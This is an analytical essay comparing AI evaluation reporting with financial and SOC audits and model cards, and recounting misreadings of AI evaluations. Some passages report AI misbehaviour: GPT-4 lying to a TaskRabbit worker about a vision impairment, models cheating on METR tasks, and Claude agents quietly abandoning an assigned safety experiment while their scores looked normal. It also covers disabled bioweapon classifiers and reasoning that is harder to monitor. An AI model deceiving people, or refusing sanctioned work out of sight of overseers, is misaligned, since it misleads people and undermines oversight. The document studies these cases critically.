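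Elsewhere, auditors report similar *key audit matters*. The Daily FT's *An insight into the new auditors' report* describes how the IAASB introduced them alongside other changes, including a requirement to put the opinion at the start of the report, where a hurried reader will see it first.

Investors seem to have learned little from the extra detail. In *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) found that investors mostly knew about the risks in the British reports already, because companies had disclosed them elsewhere. In *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) found no significant market reaction on average. But they also found that companies changed the footnotes the auditors had referred to, so the requirement may have affected companies' disclosures more than investors'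 views.

Buyers of AI systems might gain more from reports of critical matters than investors did, because a buyer may have no other source on how an evaluator scored a test, whereas a listed company publishes accounts every quarter and answers analysts' questions. If METR had to give GPT-5.6 Sol a pass or a fail for its time horizon, the obvious critical matter would be how to count the runs in which the model cheated.

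### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Accountants also report on technology companies. A business that gives its customers' data to a cloud provider often asks for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. TXCPA's *Enhancing the Value of SOC Reports During a Pandemic* (2021) describes five SOC reporting options for different audiences. Two of them show how accountants can report the same kind of work to expert and general readers.

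A SOC 2 report describes a company's controls over customer data, the accountant's tests of them and the results. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. The accountant restricts the report to readers who know enough about the company's system and services, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains. A SOC 3 report gives the accountant's opinion on the same subjects but leaves out the detailed tests and results. It is short and anyone may read it, so a company can put it on its website.

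Companies often treat the long report as a seal anyway by advertising "SOC 2 certification". In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki objects that SOC 2 is not a certification. A SOC 2 report provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit, but it can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two companies could therefore display the same badge even if an accountant had examined privacy at only one of them.

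In February 2026, accountants warned in the Journal of Accountancy that some software vendors were promising SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and passing the work to small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained of reports that were identical except for the client's logo.

The following month, an anonymous investigation, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), alleged that Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance software, fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which the audit firms rubber-stamped. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve, which had been valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

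Delve denied much of this. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it replied that its templates were "starting points only" and that companies using the same widely accepted controls will have similar reports. That could explain why two companies describe their password rules in the same words, but not the separate allegation that an auditor's conclusion existed before the client had described its own system.

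All 259 of the leaked Type II reports recorded no security incidents, which Cyber Matters considers extraordinarily unlikely. But this is strong evidence against the reports only if young software companies have reportable incidents fairly often. By the rule of three, 259 clean records are consistent with an incident rate of up to about 1.2% per company. If 1% of such companies normally had an incident to report, all 259 reports would be clean about 7% of the time, but if 5% did, the chance would be about one in 600,000.

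Even if DeepDelver was wrong about Delve, the case exposes a weakness in detailed reports. A reader with one well-written SOC 2 report can't tell whether the accountant did the work. Copying becomes obvious only when somebody compares several reports, which in this case took a leak. The restriction on readership is meant to keep outsiders from misreading a report, but it also makes such comparisons difficult and so protects careless accountants from scrutiny.

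The AICPA's response relies on comparison too. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of elevated risk may select about five files and compare them. Engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards. AI evaluators could make such comparisons much easier by publishing their reports in one place.

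The AICPA has also warned accountants about contracts with software vendors. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements*, any arrangement that limits an accountant's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies can threaten independence. Many AI evaluators would struggle to meet that standard, since developers decide what access evaluators get and when.

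### One AI result in three forms of words

In the earlier example, an evaluator sent Larkspur 3.1 400 phishing requests and received six usable emails. To express an opinion on this result, the evaluator would need something to measure it against. Suppose that an invented Standard X allows usable emails in reply to at most 5% of such requests. A reasonable-assurance opinion might read:

> In our opinion, Larkspur 3.1, with its standard filters on, complied in all material respects with the 5% limit in Standard X between 4 and 8 May.

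For limited assurance, the evaluator would write:

> Based on our limited procedures, nothing came to our attention that caused us to believe that Larkspur 3.1 exceeded the 5% limit in Standard X between 4 and 8 May.

And a report on agreed-upon procedures might read:

> Between 4 and 8 May, we sent Larkspur 3.1 the 400 requests in the appendix, each in a new conversation with standard filters on. We checked every reply against the four-point checklist agreed with the developer. Six replies met all four points. We express no opinion on Larkspur's safety and do not vouch for the choice of requests.

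Six phishing emails came to the evaluator's attention, but they didn't suggest a rate above 5%. Many people would take the limited-assurance version to mean that the evaluator saw none, so an evaluator who uses this wording should print the count beside it.

The evaluator can't just pick the version the developer prefers, because each requires different work. For the agreed-upon procedures, the evaluator only has to carry out the listed checks correctly. To give a positive opinion, the evaluator would have to establish that the requests resembled those covered by Standard X, that the reviewers recognised usable emails reliably, and that the developer served the same version all week. The number of requests is not the main obstacle to a positive opinion, because the 95% interval for Larkspur's rate, 0.7% to 3.2%, is well below the limit.

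### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Standard X doesn't exist, and AI has no general rulebook like the one behind the word "fairly" in an audit opinion. Fathom notes that evaluators usually work out the criteria with each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define "good" every time. This can produce a test that suits the client's product, but two evaluators could both write "in our opinion, safe" and mean different things. Until shared criteria exist, an evaluator who gives an opinion has to state the criteria beside it.

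Even agreed-upon procedures don't transfer neatly to AI evaluation. The IAASB expects different accountants who perform the same checks to get equivalent results. Two accountants who count the same 37 contracts should both get 37. But Larkspur's replies vary, so if two evaluators send it the same 400 requests, one could easily get four usable emails and the other nine. The evaluators can report an interval to account for this variation. Attacks on safeguards are harder to treat as agreed-upon procedures, since the result depends so much on the attacker's skill and effort.

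Accounts also record past transactions, which do not change, so an opinion on them can remain correct for years. Brundage and colleagues, who propose four assurance levels for AI audits, warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. The tests change too, so an evaluator who gave a clean opinion after testing with a small token budget might have to withdraw it after a test with a larger one, even if the model is the same.

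## Do model cards and system cards tell readers what was checked?

AI developers have published descriptions of their own tests for years, usually without an overall verdict. Their model cards and system cards therefore show what readers learn from detailed reports when developers choose what to include.

### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page record. The team, most of whom worked at Google, worried that organisations were using models in hiring, medicine and policing without knowing where the models failed.

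"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section also covers uses the model is not meant for, such as analyzing very short texts.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly calls for developers to break results down by group and condition, and by combinations of groups. It gives the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Separate accuracy figures for women and for Black people could similarly hide a model's failures on Black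 women.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for software that detects smiles in photographs. The software's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

None of the nine sections gives a verdict on the model. Mitchell and colleagues don't argue against verdicts, but their breakdowns make a single one hard to give, since the smile detector might be good enough for sorting holiday photos of young people and unsuitable for other uses. They intend a card to accompany a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks. The template has no section for that review, so readers get some of the evidence for the decision but not the reasoning.

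### What 32,111 model cards contained

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers every model listed there on 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Software then sorted the contents by looking for keywords in the headings and text. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. This method can detect whether a developer wrote about a subject, but not whether the information was correct or useful.

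| Section | All 32,111 cards | The 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but only about one in six described how they had evaluated it. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjustment for model type.

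A card's limitations section doesn't always include a limitation found by testing. In the 100 most downloaded cards, 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it what is likely to go wrong.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller check, reports that over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics. This more favorable result may come from how the cards were chosen and coded, so it isn't good evidence that developers have improved.

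Liang and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see whether better cards lead to more downloads. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes per card on average. The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

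| Batch | Models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads for the first batch grew no more than those for its comparison group, which rose by 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. But the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload, so it doesn't explain the difference between the batches very well. The smaller batch showed a large effect and the larger one showed none, which leaves the overall effect on downloads uncertain. Downloads also don't show whether anyone chose a more suitable model because of the card.

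### What frontier developers disclose

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the model cards there may not represent what large AI companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including their disclosures about training data, energy use and evaluations. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

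Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its indicators, raised the bar for several of them, and added companies, including xAI. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish results for their models' capabilities and risks but give limited information about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers couldn't judge how much this overlap had raised the scores. The index doesn't measure safety, so a company could earn points by reporting a bad result.

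Reed and two colleagues looked more closely at chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. They scored each test against the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped write, and invited the developers to object.

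Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part, and none met the other seven. The reporting on any single test met fewer. OpenAI's report met at least part of 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, including specific steps towards making them usable. Readers couldn't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

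The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but couldn't judge how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added scores that human experts had achieved on the same six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. On one of these tests, the experts had answered a harder version, which makes that comparison unfair to them. Even so, a biosecurity official would probably draw different conclusions from learning that a model is about as good as an expert than from learning that it is better than its predecessor.

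### Tracing one claim in a 2026 system card

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which is more than 200 pages long, Anthropic claims that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, the saved version of the model that customers use. Customers have to rely on this claim to apply any of the card's results.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tried to match the latest safety documents from nine AI providers to the models those providers were serving. Readers can use the findings to trace Anthropic's claim to the methods behind it.

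| What a reader needs | What the reader can find |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested | A fixed identifier that customers can request |
| That version's score on each test of dangerous abilities | For some tests, the highest score across several internal versions |
| Proof that Anthropic is serving the tested version | Anthropic's own label for the model |
| Confirmation that the hidden instructions and safety filters are still the same | No public way to check |
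| The content policy that applied to the tested version | A policy for the whole service |

Anthropic does better on the first row than the other eight providers, none of which named the tested version precisely enough. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" through OpenAI's API, but the card doesn't specify which one produced the results.

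The second row limits the original claim. Some of the versions behind the highest scores had no safeguards, so not every number in the card describes the released model. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution, because a low maximum means every version scored low. But if the maximum is high, the reader can't tell whether the released model is that capable.

The remaining rows concern what happened after the test. Abraham and Bucknall say outsiders can't check whether Anthropic serves the same model it tested. They found no evidence that it serves a different one, but they couldn't look for such evidence inside the company. Outsiders couldn't check this for any of the nine providers, although seven published numerical safety results. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

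A better link between the test and the product seems technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a *content hash*, a code computed from its files that changes if the files change. An evaluator can record the hash and later check whether it is still the same. The evaluator would still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

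### Developers choose what to test and how to count it

Some choices that look technical affect how dangerous a model appears. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what the model could do, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026).

Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 20. It scores 80% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, but 50% if refusals count as failures. The higher figure is the safer assumption, since somebody might find a way past the refusals. A reader who wants to know what the model did also needs the number of refusals.

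Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a purely technical one. She also notes that, according to the card, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Readers learned about the problem, but more testing alone wouldn't show whether the release was justified.

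Developers also set their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing severe risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Readers don't learn much from a system card reporting that a model stayed below such a threshold.

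One reply is to make some fields mandatory. Martino Lena wants the European Union's AI Office to maintain a public list of the points where developers have to make value judgements. Developers would have to disclose and explain their choice at each point, but the AI Office wouldn't tell them what to choose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist that lets developers mark some items "not tested". If Larkspur's developer had to fill in a row for Spanish, a bank could see the gap even if it hadn't thought to ask about Spanish. However, a list can expose only the gaps its writers thought of, and a developer can tick a box after a very weak test.

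Outside review can deal with both problems if the reviewer is free to choose the tests and has the deep access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have. Mitchell and colleagues recommended third-party audits for a similar reason, because a card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results.

Providers' terms of service can hinder independent testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking explicitly or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, which had the second-highest total disclosure score, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. This would help with public models, but a reviewer who needs an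 unreleased version would still depend on the developer for access.

A reviewer's report can also leave out important details, such as whether the reviewer ran any new tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) therefore proposes that evaluators document the context of the audit as well as the system.

### Long reports can hide the main limitation

Mitchell and colleagues imagined a model card of one or two pages. OpenAI's GPT-5 card has about 40 pages, and the Opus 4.7 card has about 200. Much of the extra length may be useful to specialists, but a hospital manager who reads only the summary could easily miss that some scores came from versions of the model without safeguards.

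Adding a short, standard summary on top of the full report would address this problem better than shortening the report itself. The reports that Reed and colleagues examined already left out too much, and cutting them would make that worse. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for such a summary.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that presents the same evidence in two ways. Researchers can see the settings for each result and which ones are missing. The default view, for other readers, has a short note on what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. If the prompts are missing, this view displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

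The people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed generally liked the site, and one policy specialist thought it would save a huge amount of time. But the team interviewed only 12 people and hasn't yet systematically studied how well readers understand the site. Somebody also has to choose the main caveat. A developer may pick the least embarrassing one, so an outside evaluator should probably write that part of the summary or at least approve it.

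### Different formats make comparison difficult

All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included SecureBio's virology test, but in different versions. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. A reader with all three reports therefore couldn't rank the models on virology with much confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also grouped 101,955 published results for 5,816 models by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. The most commonly missing settings were the maximum answer length and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's answers are.

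Developers' own reports were the least complete. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers reported none.

Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Ghosh and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Others may come from different test settings, but readers can't confirm this when reports omit the settings.

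Supporters of detailed reporting recommend common templates, such as the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues. Templates would fix many of the simpler omissions. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fill some gaps just by copying the number of questions or the human scores from a benchmark's original paper.

However, developers have often ignored forms they must fill in by hand. Ghosh and colleagues therefore collect information automatically from existing sources and show readers what is missing, without giving grades or a pass mark. The Hugging Face study provides some evidence that automation helps, since software had apparently written 85% of the environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found. Testing software could similarly record the model version, temperature and token budget during each run and add them to the report.

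Automation can't recover a setting that nobody recorded or published. A shared template doesn't make two different tests comparable; it can only show readers why they aren't, for example because one developer allowed ten times as many tokens as another.

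## How do people misread evaluation results and safety marks?

Readers can misunderstand a result even when the evaluator has stated its limits. Since 2023, this has happened with some of the best-known AI evaluations. In several cases, somebody published a correction that shows what readers got wrong.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions of the model. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. It found the versions it tested ineffective at this.

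OpenAI's system card stated the main limits of that finding. ARC couldn't train the model further for the task, and it didn't have the final version, which had a longer context and solved some problems better. According to the card, ARC would need to do that extra training on the final version and test it before anyone could reliably judge the risk. Somebody who remembers only that "ARC tested GPT-4 and it couldn't replicate" applies the result to the wrong version and forgets the conditions of the test. The card also said that ARC's participation was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans to release GPT-4, so OpenAI presumably expected some readers to treat it as one.

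The most famous part of the same card led people to the opposite mistake. In a short extract, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job hiring site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) concluded that "apparently anything is possible" for a bot with cash to spend on TaskRabbit, and presented the extract as an example of how GPT-4 would try to get into a website.

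METR's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller, less dramatic account. The agent's instructions were to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and they included a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with a balance of $250. ARC hadn't built a browsing tool yet, so a researcher clicked and typed for the model and described each page to it in text. The worker opened the account, but the agent met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with their own, which pointed out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

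The model did come up with the lie that made the story famous. When the worker asked, with a laughing reaction, whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should make up an excuse and then claimed to have a vision impairment. But it never got into the account. It left the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip before submitting their answer to a second CAPTCHA, and by then the puzzle had timed out.

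This is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person in the course of a task, but poor evidence that it could get past CAPTCHAs without help from ARC. Readers of the system card couldn't have known about this weakness, because the extract left out the researcher's part. METR explains that ARC let people help the agent over seemingly trivial obstacles to explore what slightly better models might do. ARC dropped this kind of help in its next report.

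That next report also needed a clarification. ARC had built example agents on top of existing models and given them a list of tasks, including counting the dogs in a picture. ARC had to explain that it wasn't claiming GPT-4 couldn't do this. It had sampled each answer only once, and it had seen some agents solve the task or come close.

### The 90th percentile on the bar exam

OpenAI also announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Many people repeated the percentile, which is easier to understand than the score, and took it to mean that GPT-4 had beaten nine out of ten aspiring lawyers.

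*Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) checked GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. Its score of 298 is near the 90th percentile among people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. However, many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
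|---|---|---|
| July candidates | Below the 69th percentile | About the 48th |
| First-time candidates | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

The last row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, and it places the model slightly below the middle. On the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work than multiple-choice questions are, about 85% of the people who passed scored higher than GPT-4.

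Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original testers had graded the essays, so even 298 may be too high. But most of the drop in the percentile comes from changing the comparison group, which OpenAI's headline claim didn't name. Martínez could redo the comparison because OpenAI had published the score. If OpenAI had announced only that GPT-4 "performs like a top lawyer", nobody could have worked out what was wrong with the claim.

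### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including from recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it publicised an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue's press release quoted a conclusion that the company's assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected in *Independent Auditors Are Struggling to Hold AI Companies Accountable* (2021) that the audit didn't support such a broad claim. The auditors had examined one use of HireVue's products, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, but not the practices that had drawn the most criticism, such as analysing applicants' faces and predicting how well they would do the job.

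Anyone who wanted to check this had to request the audit from HireVue and accept conditions on its use, while the press release was public. An applicant who had failed a different HireVue assessment could therefore easily have learned that an auditor had approved "HireVue", but would have found it much harder to learn that nobody had audited the one they took.

The auditors might have prevented this with a contract requiring HireVue to state which assessment they had examined whenever it quoted their conclusion. A narrower report wouldn't have helped, because they seem to have described their scope accurately.

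### How long an AI can work on its own

Many people misread METR's time horizon as how long a model can work unaided, even though METR defines the figure carefully and publishes the definition next to the chart. The time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, usually with 50% reliability, based on how long those tasks take humans. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* correctly explains that a one-hour task is one that would take a competent human about an hour, but in the next paragraph it sums up METR's question as how long a model can keep working on its own.

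METR says in its list of frequently asked questions that a model's time horizon is not the length of time it can work on its own. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour time horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in half an hour, or work all night on another such task and fail.

In January, METR (2026) published a longer list of misinterpretations by one of the main researchers behind the original study. A time horizon of five hours means that the model is expected to succeed at about 50% of five-hour tasks, but some readers think they can hand over any task shorter than that. Some tasks aren't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR mostly measured software and research tasks, but other readers apply the figure to work in general. Time horizons for using a computer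 by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, and the researcher estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

People also take time horizon estimates too literally. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

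Readers can understand two time horizons correctly and still compare them wrongly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

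People often draw much grander conclusions from the chart than this. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used it to argue that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety have cited it as evidence of a coming apocalypse, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus acknowledged that METR's paper hadn't extended its findings to tasks in general, and blamed social media posts for doing so.

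Some misreadings of the chart understate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest. The tasks were unusually well specified, which helps an AI a great deal. A manager who treated the time horizon as a limit on project length would not have attempted these projects.

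Some critics think people trust the chart too much even when they read it correctly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls it flawed research that won over even experts because it made a story they already believed look rigorous. Explaining the chart better wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about METR's tasks and methods.

METR has kept adding corrections and caveats, including a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. The update also includes work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Readers would have trouble guessing that result from a chart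 of software tasks.

The name "time horizon" probably causes some of the confusion. It sounds like a measure of how long a model can keep working, and it can appear in a headline without the definition. "Completes half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours" is clumsier and still leaves out how results vary between runs, but a journalist who copied it would make a much smaller mistake.

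### One rating in a 186-page report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on its own models. Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that most of the coverage led with this change. An engineering blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), observed that most outside discussion centred on that one rating.

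Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and raised its risk rating to reflect its uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reader could easily mistake the higher rating for a finding that Anthropic's models were more dangerous.

The Next Web argued that the document's most serious disclosure was instead a lapse in Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to block such help. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no record of flagged conversations to review.

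When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but more likely than before that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

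The Next Web's headline can mislead too. Someone who sees only "133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off" might think the chats were about weapons, when nearly all of them were unrelated. Still, The Next Web has a good case that the gap mattered more than the change of rating, because a safeguard had failed for eleven months, whereas the new rating was mostly a different summary of similar evidence. Journalists could report the rating in one sentence because it was a verdict and had a previous value to compare with, while explaining the gap took several paragraphs.

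Evaluators who add a verdict to a long report should expect reporters in a hurry to repeat the verdict and leave out the limitations. If Anthropic had printed the classifier gap next to the rating in the summary box, those reporters could still have left it out, but only deliberately.

### The mistakes behind the cases

| Case | What went wrong | Was the limit published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
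| ARC's replication tests | People could take early versions for the released model, and failure for inability | Yes, in the system card |
| The CAPTCHA story | Readers took a run with human help for unaided work | No |
| The bar exam | A rank among February candidates became a rank among all candidates | Not in the headline claim |
| HireVue | Publicity stretched an audit of one assessment to cover the company's assessments | Yes, in the audit |
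| Time horizons | Readers took human working time for the AI's running time | Yes, with the chart |
| The Risk Report | Coverage centred on one rating | Yes, elsewhere in the document |

The simplest error is to apply a result to the *wrong system*. HireVue's publicity encouraged this, and so did the use of the name "GPT-4" for both the early versions ARC tested and the one customers got. Evaluators can easily fix this by naming the version or product in the same sentence as the result.

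Applying a result under the *wrong conditions* is harder to prevent because there are so many conditions. The CAPTCHA story omitted the human help, and the bar exam claim omitted the comparison group, though each detail would have fitted into one clause. An evaluator can't put every setting in the headline, but can include the one condition that would change a reader's mind.

*Reading an absence of evidence as safety* is the most dangerous mistake for people who rely on safety tests. ARC's agents failed to replicate, which could mean that GPT-4 lacked the ability or that ARC hadn't built a good enough agent. Developers make this mistake about their own systems too. When Anthropic published its February report, the contractor platforms were producing no alarms because the alarms were off, and Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic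 has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also describes a smaller example. Several Claude agents were working on a safety experiment and recording their decisions in a shared notebook. One of them decided to stop looking for new techniques because it was uneasy about the task, and others followed. The automated scores stayed normal. Researchers found out three days later, when somebody wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. Anyone who reports "no alerts" should therefore also say whether anybody tested the alerts, for example with an input that should trigger one.

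Readers also treat an evaluator's involvement as approval, because they usually expect a company to mention an outside reviewer only if the reviewer was satisfied. OpenAI tried to prevent this misreading with its warning about endorsement, while HireVue benefited from it.

The misreading of time horizons doesn't fit any of these categories. People who think a five-hour time horizon means five hours of unaided work may have the right model and conditions in mind, but they misunderstand what the number measures. Seals are less prone to this error because they don't have numbers, although people can just as easily misunderstand what "safe" means.

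Three of the results that people overstated came from careful, narrow work: ARC's replication tests, the HireVue audit and METR's time horizons. This suggests that scoped attestations don't prevent misreading. The cases are not a fair sample, though, because people write corrections mainly when there is something precise to correct. Engler could compare HireVue's publicity with the audit's stated scope. If the auditors had instead issued a badge saying "Fair AI", applicants might have misread it just as badly, and Engler would have had no stated scope to use for comparison.

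### Do certification labels make people trust AI?

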